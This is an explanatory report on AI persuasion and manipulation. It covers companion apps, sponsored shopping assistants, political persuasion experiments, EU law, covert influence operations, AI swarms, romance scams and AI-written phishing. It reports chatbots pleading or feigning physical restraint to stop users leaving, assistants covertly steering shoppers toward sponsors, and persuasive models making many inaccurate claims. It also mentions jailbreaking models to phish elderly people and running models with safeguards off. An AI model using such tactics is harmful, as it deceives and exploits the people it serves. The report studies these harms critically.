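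To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. Each person received one kind of reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
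| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm, with "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, sounds so large partly because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost no messages afterwards. The most effective reply kept people in the conversation for about 80 seconds longer. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so they may not have minded staying.

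The replies kept people talking by making them curious or angry, and enjoyment explained none of the effect. In three quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. Many people were just being polite, even to a chatbot that had pretended to grab their arm. Promising "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so this tactic doesn't depend on attachment.

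In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how they would react. The pleading and the arm-grabbing made them markedly more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others. The promise of "one more thing" had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic therefore drew the least backlash, so competition for customers would do little to remove it.

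The audit cannot show how the replies came about. A company may have written them into its instructions, training on engagement may have favored them, or the model may have learned them from fiction about clingy lovers. On Character.ai, users also write many of the characters themselves. De Freitas and colleagues see the apps as actively exploiting the goodbye. The commercial incentive and the absence of such replies from Flourish fit that reading but don't prove that anyone planned it. However, an operator can check how its own app responds to goodbyes in an afternoon, and if it does so and changes nothing, it can no longer call the effect unintended.

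### What a count of tactics can show

A regulator or developer might try to limit such influence by listing manipulative tactics and counting how often a chatbot uses them. The Google DeepMind experiments with Gemini 3 Pro are the best test so far of whether that count predicts influence. They had 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. About a third talked to a chatbot whose prompt asked for manipulative tactics, about a third talked to one whose prompt gave only a covert goal, and the rest read one-sided cards. In the public-policy conversations, tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second.

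The chatbot was most effective in the finance experiments. Participants in the United Kingdom divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They then received arguments for one of the funds from the chatbot or the cards, divided the money again, and could stake a £1 bonus on their strategy. Participants in the other countries did the same with amounts in their local currency. Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes in each subject area.

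| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | More often with either prompt than with the cards | Most often with the tactics prompt, then the milder prompt, then the cards | Less often with the milder prompt than with the cards |
| Switched sides | More often with either prompt than with the cards | More often with either prompt than with the cards | Most often with the tactics prompt |
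| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | More often with either prompt than with the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | No significant difference | More often with either prompt than with the cards | No significant difference |

The prompt that asked for tactics had a reported advantage over the milder one on only two of these twelve outcomes. Both were in finance and health, where the researchers did not count tactics because they had checked their automatic judge only on public policy. More tactics may have brought more success there. In public policy, where they did count tactics, the extra ones brought no detectable gain.

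There are several likely reasons. Some tactics put people off, as the pleading companion did. Counting tactics also gives a clumsy guilt trip the same weight as a false promise that changes someone's decision. The milder prompt still let the model do most of what persuades people, such as choosing which facts to mention and answering objections.

Results also differed between countries on every outcome in every subject, mostly because India differed from the other two. On public policy, for example, Indian participants were more likely to sign a petition or give up money, even though fewer of them came to hold their view more strongly. The model used more tactics with simulated participants than with real ones under both prompts. A count made with simulated users in one country may therefore be a poor guide to another country, or even to real people in the same country.

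Published tests of chatbots have a similar limit. DarkBench, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, checks single replies for manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and attempts to keep a user talking. Such a test can detect a message like "Please don't leave, I need you!" but can't measure how it affects the reader.

An assistant can steer a customer without sending any message that would count as manipulative. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study an assistant that favours a sponsor through the questions it asks. Such an assistant might ask someone buying headphones about battery life, where the sponsored pair does well, and never about comfort, which she cares about more. She answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the sponsored pair because it best fits her answers. Every message is polite and accurate.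 If regulators penalised listed tactics, companies would have a reason to move towards methods like this one, much as the booking chatbot moved from lying to discouragement once a filter removed the lies.

Counting is still useful for finding process harm, which is what the list describes. For outcomes, it would be better to compare what people choose with and without the operator's goal in the prompt, as the book experiment in effect did. For behaviour that came from training, it would be better to compare the replies to users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem. Outsiders rarely have the access these tests need, whether to the system prompt or to the sort of conversations the model was trained on.

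### Where the law draws the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues also count process harm, which comes from the manipulative process itself.

The argument for the Act's threshold is that a ban on every manipulative sentence would expose much ordinary selling to heavy fines. Shops, charities and friends all appeal to guilt and fear, and even researchers with a full transcript find it hard to tell a fair appeal from an unfair one. The threshold limits the ban to serious cases, and because it includes likely harm, regulators can act before anyone is hurt. A chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's drug use could well meet the threshold.

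The case for a process test is partly practical, because developers can examine a model's tactics before release but not its effects on users. Losses can also be large in total even when each person loses too little to count as significant or to justify a complaint. If a million users a day each lost 80 seconds to a manipulative goodbye, the total would be about 22,000 hours a day.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The wording of this ban does not require proof of significant harm. Lawmakers can evidently omit a harm threshold when the forbidden act is easy to define. Manipulation in general is not easy to define, but particular practices might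 be, such as pressing a user who has said goodbye to stay, or giving a shopping assistant a hidden sponsor.

In Akbulut and colleagues' reading, the Act's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The code is for companies that provide models, so it does not cover a companion app built on another company's model.

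EU enforcement has so far focused on problems other than this kind of influence. The European Commission's AI Office gained powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The requests concerned copyright and the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules. The AI Office also oversees products made by the company that built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, while national authorities oversee most others.

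Since August, chatbots in the EU have also had to identify themselves as automated. Users still aren't told whose interests the chatbot serves, and the book buyers who followed the chatbot's recommendations already knew it was a chatbot. The Commission has set up one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Complaints will reveal little of this kind of influence if, as in the book experiment, fewer than one person in four notices it. The whistleblower tool is more promising, because employees may have read the system prompt or seen what the training rewarded.

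## Persuading large numbers of people

A company that steers its own customers already has their attention, but political campaigns and governments often want to persuade people who never asked to hear from them. Until recently, they had to hire people to talk to the public or send everyone much the same message. A chatbot can make its case to each person in a separate conversation. The political effect depends on how persuasive these conversations are and how many people will sit through one.

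### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue on one of 707 issues. They measured its effect as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

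GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.6 points |
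| A prompt asking for facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, whose makers train them in different and undisclosed ways, size made no reliable difference. The difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o was bigger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer can therefore make a chatbot much more persuasive through further training alone, perhaps without meaning to.

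People without a large laboratory can do something similar. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to copy the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

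Personalisation had only a small effect, which is perhaps the most surprising result because much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to the individual. The researchers told the model what the participant thought and why, and in some versions also used details such as age and party. No version increased persuasion by more than a point. However, every model could already respond to whatever the participant typed, so the experiment measured only the value of knowing more in advance.

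The other prompts drew on theories of persuasion, and some did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values. Asking for facts worked best, but it made the models' claims less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all the models' claims to be more accurate than not. The figure for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 78% under the other prompts and 62% under the prompt that asked for facts. That prompt also led it to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Its accuracy may have fallen because it ran out of true claims to make about minor policies.

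The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in conversations with these settings were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with people who are good at persuading, which the evidence above does not. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They used six AI models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

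The researchers took several steps to help the humans. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten policy positions everyone would argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was selected through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.

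| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

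The changes are relative to a chat with an AI on a neutral topic. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about half as many claims again per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by a point, which could be chance. (The last two rows of the table understate the narrowing of the gap, because the 4.6 averages the AI's results over three experiments. Against the AI in their own experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after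 it.)

A different change, limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed, cut its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.6. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. People talked to the limited AI for as many turns as to the normal one, so the normal AI's lead did not come from longer conversations.

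In the last experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus after the conversation to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraising firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is better established. The canvassers had to type, though they presumably do most of their work aloud, and participants were giving away a bonus, which is easier than giving away their own money.

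### Many claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than humans because it gives people more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

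Participants' ratings are consistent with this. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much, and it seemed more human.

Accuracy seems to matter much less. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims (75% instead of 89%). Participants could barely tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The problem of the overconfident reader recurs here at greater speed, because with 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, a participant has around 23 seconds per claim, including the time to read and reply.

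False claims do not seem to be especially persuasive, though. In the 2025 experiments, researchers told one model to make up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that making many claims persuades people, and that pushing a model to make more claims leads to more errors.

The debaters' results are a weak point in this account. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they went from roughly three claims to fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made about 12, more than twice as many, but was no more persuasive. Debaters may choose their claims better, or listeners may respond to something about a practised human that a count of claims leaves out. The speed limit also changed message length, delay and the number of claims at once, so its effect cannot be traced to any one of them. It is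 also unclear why more claims would help. Each claim could persuade people a little more, a longer list could be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener, or people could take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

If this account is roughly right, speed is the communicative ability that matters most here, and people cannot acquire it by practice. If so, some of the earlier remedies also seem irrelevant. Counting guilt trips and instances of false urgency would probably turn up little in a conversation made up of statistics, even if a third of them were wrong. Developers can do more about accuracy than listeners can. The models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

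### How long it lasts and whom it reaches

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions replied. Across their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what participants did with a second £1 about four and a half months later.

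The decline seems to be gradual. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The effect that lasted longer is small, but it came from a single conversation, and it suggests that people had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance, but the AI's advantage over humans remained after they adjusted for people who did not reply.

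Payment also matters, because participants earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to talk to someone, while a voter at home can leave the conversation. Both sets of experiments used a medium and a length that suit AI, and the persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed. A friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive than a debating champion.

The number of people a campaign reaches may therefore matter more than how well it argues. If 1% of an electorate had a conversation like these, the average opinion across the whole electorate would move by 0.13 points straight afterwards and by 0.02 points some months later. Doubling the chatbot's skill would double those figures, but so would reaching another 1% of voters. Opinions about well-known candidates may also be harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and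 Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

The companies that run general-purpose chatbots already have the reach that a campaign lacks. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. These people want information and would probably not sit through a sales pitch. But a company could slightly influence a great many of them by deciding which positions its model will argue for or which facts it mentions first. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give power to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if every campaign had equal access to the technology.

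### The case for better-informed citizens

The same findings also point to possible benefits. If a chatbot changes people's minds by giving them relevant facts, that is close to rational persuasion, and they may learn from it. A small charity that could never afford canvassers could make its case as well as a large one. Participants also rated the AI fundraiser as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers.

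Whether this benefits anyone depends on what it replaces. A chatbot whose claims are 80% accurate is an improvement on a misleading leaflet but not on a good newspaper. It also matters whether people can take in so much at once. A listener who remembers only that one side had a lot of arguments is not usefully better informed. The experiments measured how much people felt they had learned, but people felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones, so the feeling is not good evidence of knowledge. One-sidedness is also a problem, because a model could make 37 true claims and leave out the four that count against its position. Having two chatbots argue opposite sides would help if people were willing to hear both.

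### Covert operations in 2025 and 2026

A covert influence operation tries to change public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it. Documented operations rarely resemble the experiments. Most operators used AI to write posts, comments and articles, which people scrolled past, and few held long conversations.

OpenAI publishes reports on operators it has caught using ChatGPT. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, including criminal ones, and that they mostly added AI to work they were already doing. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, from 1 (lowest impact) to 6. A 3 means an operation reached several communities on several platforms, and a 4 means it reached the mainstream media.

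| Operation | What the operators did | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", linked to China | Posted on one platform | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, from Russia | Promoted a supposed think tank with an index of countries' "sovereignty" | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian Rybar network | Wrote posts in bulk for many accounts | High 3 |
| "Trolling Stone", run from several countries | Defended an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 |
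| "No Bell", probably from Russia | Placed articles in African news outlets | Low 4 |

The two operations with the highest ratings earned them by getting articles into real news outlets. Both were close to failures on Facebook. Typical posts from the Argentinian operation drew fewer than ten reactions, and most of its comments appeared under its own articles. The African operation's articles often carried the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly of the University of Bergen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found no credible evidence that he exists beyond 53 articles under his name.

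Fish Food is close to a natural experiment on why some posts succeed. An operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The same model wrote them on the same day, and only the audience differed much. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets is a small sample, but the result fits the argument about reach.

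The operators behind the International Burke Institute tried to appear credible instead. Its website listed famous scholars as its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of a sample of 36 of its articles were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT wrote only the posts that advertised the site. The operation's audiences were still small, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers on each Telegram channel. Later that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that also hid behind invented journalists or a think tank.

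Some operations target only a few people, and can succeed by silencing them without persuading anyone. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, many of them used against individual dissidents. Operators claimed to have provoked one critic into arguing on X and then to have filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X did restrict his account, though OpenAI could not confirm why. The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. Most of the campaign's posts drew no response, and its videos had single-digit views.

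KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces the spread of a fake video, probably made with AI, that accused a US Senate candidate of misconduct. A new account with few followers posted the video, and 15 suspected bots shared it at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings repeated the claim. The video had around 857,000 views within a day. Researchers attribute it to a Russian group they call Storm-1516.

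However, view counts can be misleading. Another Russian-backed network seems to have bought or faked its views. One of its videos had 155,300 views but only two likes and no reposts, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. The monitoring company Cyabra looked at six midterm races and classified about 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated. These accounts, some of them run by real people, produced around one in nine posts. But real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, and UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026) reports no evidence that the fake accounts changed anyone's vote.

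OpenAI's reports cover only operators it caught using its models, and the best-run operations may be the least likely to appear in them. A low rating also describes how far a message spread, which is weak evidence of its effect on the people who saw it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. That seems right, because laboratory results show that AI can change minds when people listen, but most operators in the public record failed to reach an attentive audience.

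### Swarms of AI accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect this to change. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can operate across several platforms.

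An ordinary botnet repeats the same message on a schedule, which makes it easy to spot. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) adds a middle category, in which accounts have distinct personalities but people still direct them. Most of the operations OpenAI has described fall into that category or a lower one.

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a campaign on Twitter. About 70% of its content was seen by 1% of users, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour. They argue that a swarm of AI agents could join thousands of small communities, learn how each one talks, test many versions of a message, and stay for years.

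A swarm of AI-run accounts would persuade people mainly by creating a false consensus. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is reasonable if the others made up their own minds. Suppose an undecided reader sees 20 accounts repeat a claim, treats them as independent, and thinks each is 1.2 times as likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. Her confidence rises from 50% to 97%, even if one operator runs all 20 and would have posted the claim even if it were false. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with its user. Because each account needs to be only slightly convincing, a swarm could have a large effect without a good argument. Better communicative ability would help mainly by making the accounts look independent.

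Swarms might also influence people through other AI systems. Operators can fill the web with false stories that end up in those systems' training text. Schroeder and colleagues think a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda was built for this, because it copies articles across hundreds of websites that almost no people visit. A simpler version has already worked at least once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate. A voter who would distrust an anonymous post might well believe the same claim in an AI summary.

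The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* describes campaigns in 2026 that came close to a swarm, with hundreds of AI agents opening fake accounts and posting on their own. American officials and researchers traced the campaigns to Iran, China and two private companies in Israel. The operators used open Chinese models, usually with the safeguards switched off. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans.

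One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, denies running an influence campaign and calls its work a safety experiment. ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew account of the same events, adds that the company bought about 10,000 accounts, that agents ran about 1,000 of them, and that the model itself chose what to post about. Some accounts supported Israel's prime minister and others opposed him. Meta says its automatic systems removed most of the accounts.

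These campaigns show that agents can work with little supervision and attract followers. They do not yet show the coordination or the learning from feedback that the definition requires, and no one has measured an effect on opinion. The disagreement is about what held earlier operations back. If it was the work of writing and posting, AI has largely removed the obstacle. If it was the difficulty of getting strangers to pay attention, as the Fish Food tweets suggest, easily produced text will not help much until the accounts have built an audience, which a swarm might do by being friendly and helpful to other users for two years.

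A chatbot's refusals cannot stop an operator who runs an open model on a private computer, so most of the defences have to come from the platforms. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for accounts that act together in ways unlikely to happen by chance, regardless of whether their posts are true, so that nobody has to judge political truth. But real protest movements also post in bursts, and a capable swarm can vary its timing and wording. Platforms also have a reason not to look too hard, because fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in revenue. The proposed answer is to cut off platforms that fail audits from advertising markets or app stores, although a government could misuse this power against platforms it dislikes.

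### Labels on AI-written messages

Lawmakers have often proposed labeling AI-written messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such a label on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

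The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Support was 0.1 points higher with the AI label than with no label, and given the margin of error, a drop of more than about 1.7 points is unlikely. Readers noticed the AI label: nearly 95% of those who saw it believed that an AI was the author. The label also did not change how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older readers, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

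Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on and corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. An AI label might reduce persuasion more on a divisive issue, or when the message falsely claims personal experience. Describing the AI as an expert may also have made it more credible. Other evidence is mixed. A review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But how persuasive people judge an argument to be is different from how much it changes their views, which Gallegos and colleagues measured directly.

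The result makes sense if people are persuaded by the information itself, since learning that a machine compiled a list of facts gives a reader no particular reason to think the facts are wrong. A label could still serve other purposes, such as showing how much of a debate is automated, but only honest users would apply it. Operators in the Argentinian and African campaigns hid their use of ChatGPT by removing the dashes it often uses, in one case so carelessly that the published text no longer made sense. For covert campaigns, it is more useful to know who is paying, which a label that names only the machine doesn't reveal.

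## Fraud and impersonation

A fraudster can make a living from a few people who keep replying, whereas a covert political campaign achieves little if hardly anyone reads its posts. Some of the best evidence on how scams work concerns romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five scam victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done the low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims forced into it by the gangs. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

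### Which parts of a scam are conversation

| Stage | Depends on conversation? | What communicative AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining contacts | No | Little, though it can speed up research on a person |
| First contact | Yes | Fluent messages in many languages |
| Building trust | Yes | Attentive replies, and more chats per worker |
| The request | Yes | A familiar voice or face can make it |
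| Keeping the victim from checking | Yes | A plausible answer to each doubt, at any hour |
| Moving the money | No | Little |

Most of the work in these scams is talking to victims. In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making first contact and building trust. They followed scripts and quotas under threat of violence. Once a victim trusted them, they handed the chat to senior staff, who took the money. Other gangs may divide the work differently.

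From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Fewer than 35% described trials, such as one worker using a model to keep several chats going at once. Nobody reported a gang that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models.

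Journalists use "chatfishing" to mean letting AI conduct an online conversation, typically on a dating app, while misleading the other person about who is writing. The term covers both a shy person who has a chatbot write most of their messages and a criminal with an invented identity. Both send the same kind of text, so a recipient who recognises AI writing can't tell from that alone which of the two they are talking to.

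### Why cheaper conversations reach more people

A scammer breaks even on conversations when

*success rate = cost of a conversation ÷ gain from a success*

The figures in this part are illustrative. If a conversation costs $20 and a success yields $2,000, the scam breaks even at one success in 100 conversations. At $0.20 per conversation, it breaks even at one in 10,000.

This matters even if AI is no more convincing than a human scammer. Suppose a million people fall into three groups, and people in each group are as likely to pay a human scammer as an AI one.

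| People | Chance of success | Average takings per conversation | Worth approaching at $20? | At $0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | $40 | Yes | Yes |
| 190,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2 | No | Yes |
| 800,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $0.10 | No | No |

When the price falls, the number of targets rises twentyfold, from 10,000 to 200,000, and the number of victims roughly doubles, from 200 to 390. In the formula for expected harm, *N* rises while *q* for any given person stays the same.

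The change is bigger for a scammer who can't tell the groups apart. Across the whole million, the average conversation brings in $0.86, so approaching everybody loses money if each conversation costs $20 but makes money if it costs $0.20. Romance-baiting gangs currently spend effort on screening, and Gressel and colleagues report that the gangs drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts. Cheaper conversations make this screening less necessary. For a target with only $50 to lose, a $20 conversation breaks even at a 40% chance of success, while a $0.20 conversation breaks even at 0.4%.

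Scammers also have to pay to find each target and move the money. If that adds $5 per target, AI cuts the total from $25 to $5.20, and the break-even rate falls only from one in 80 to about one in 385. Gangs with captive workers may already pay far less than $20 per conversation. AI probably saves the most for criminals who have no such workforce, which could draw new people into fraud.

### AI-written phishing emails

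Phishing messages appear to come from a trusted source so that the reader will open a link or give away information. In 2023, human experts still wrote more effective ones than AI. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30–44% of recipients clicked the link in emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that followed an expert set of rules and 19–28% for generic phishing emails.

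The gap had closed in a second trial a year later. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people, mainly students and others linked to universities, to one of four kinds of email. The participants expected targeted marketing.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down to pass the filters | 12% |
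| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections where needed | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The two also worked differently. The AI tailored each email to its recipient after looking them up online, which gave accurate and useful results in 88% of cases. The experts wrote one invitation to a research project and sent it to everyone in their group. They might have done better by tailoring each email, but this took the researchers about 34 minutes per person when they tried it. The AI cost about four cents per email to run.

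Under the middle assumptions of the study's economic model, a phisher in a low-wage country loses about $2 an hour with expert emails and makes about $95 with automated ones. Each email earns roughly $1.70 either way, so nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the expert spends 30 minutes per recipient and the AI one minute. But the experts' email went to the whole group, and spreading their 30 minutes over 25 recipients would raise their profit to about $81 an hour. Heiding and colleagues doubt that a shared email would work on a larger and more varied group, where automatic tailoring should be profitable. The model's estimate that 2.35% of clicks lead to money also comes from legitimate marketing, and the model leaves out the work of turning a click into a payment.

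*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. The paper calls them "compromised", but they lost nothing. The test included no human-written emails for comparison. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful.

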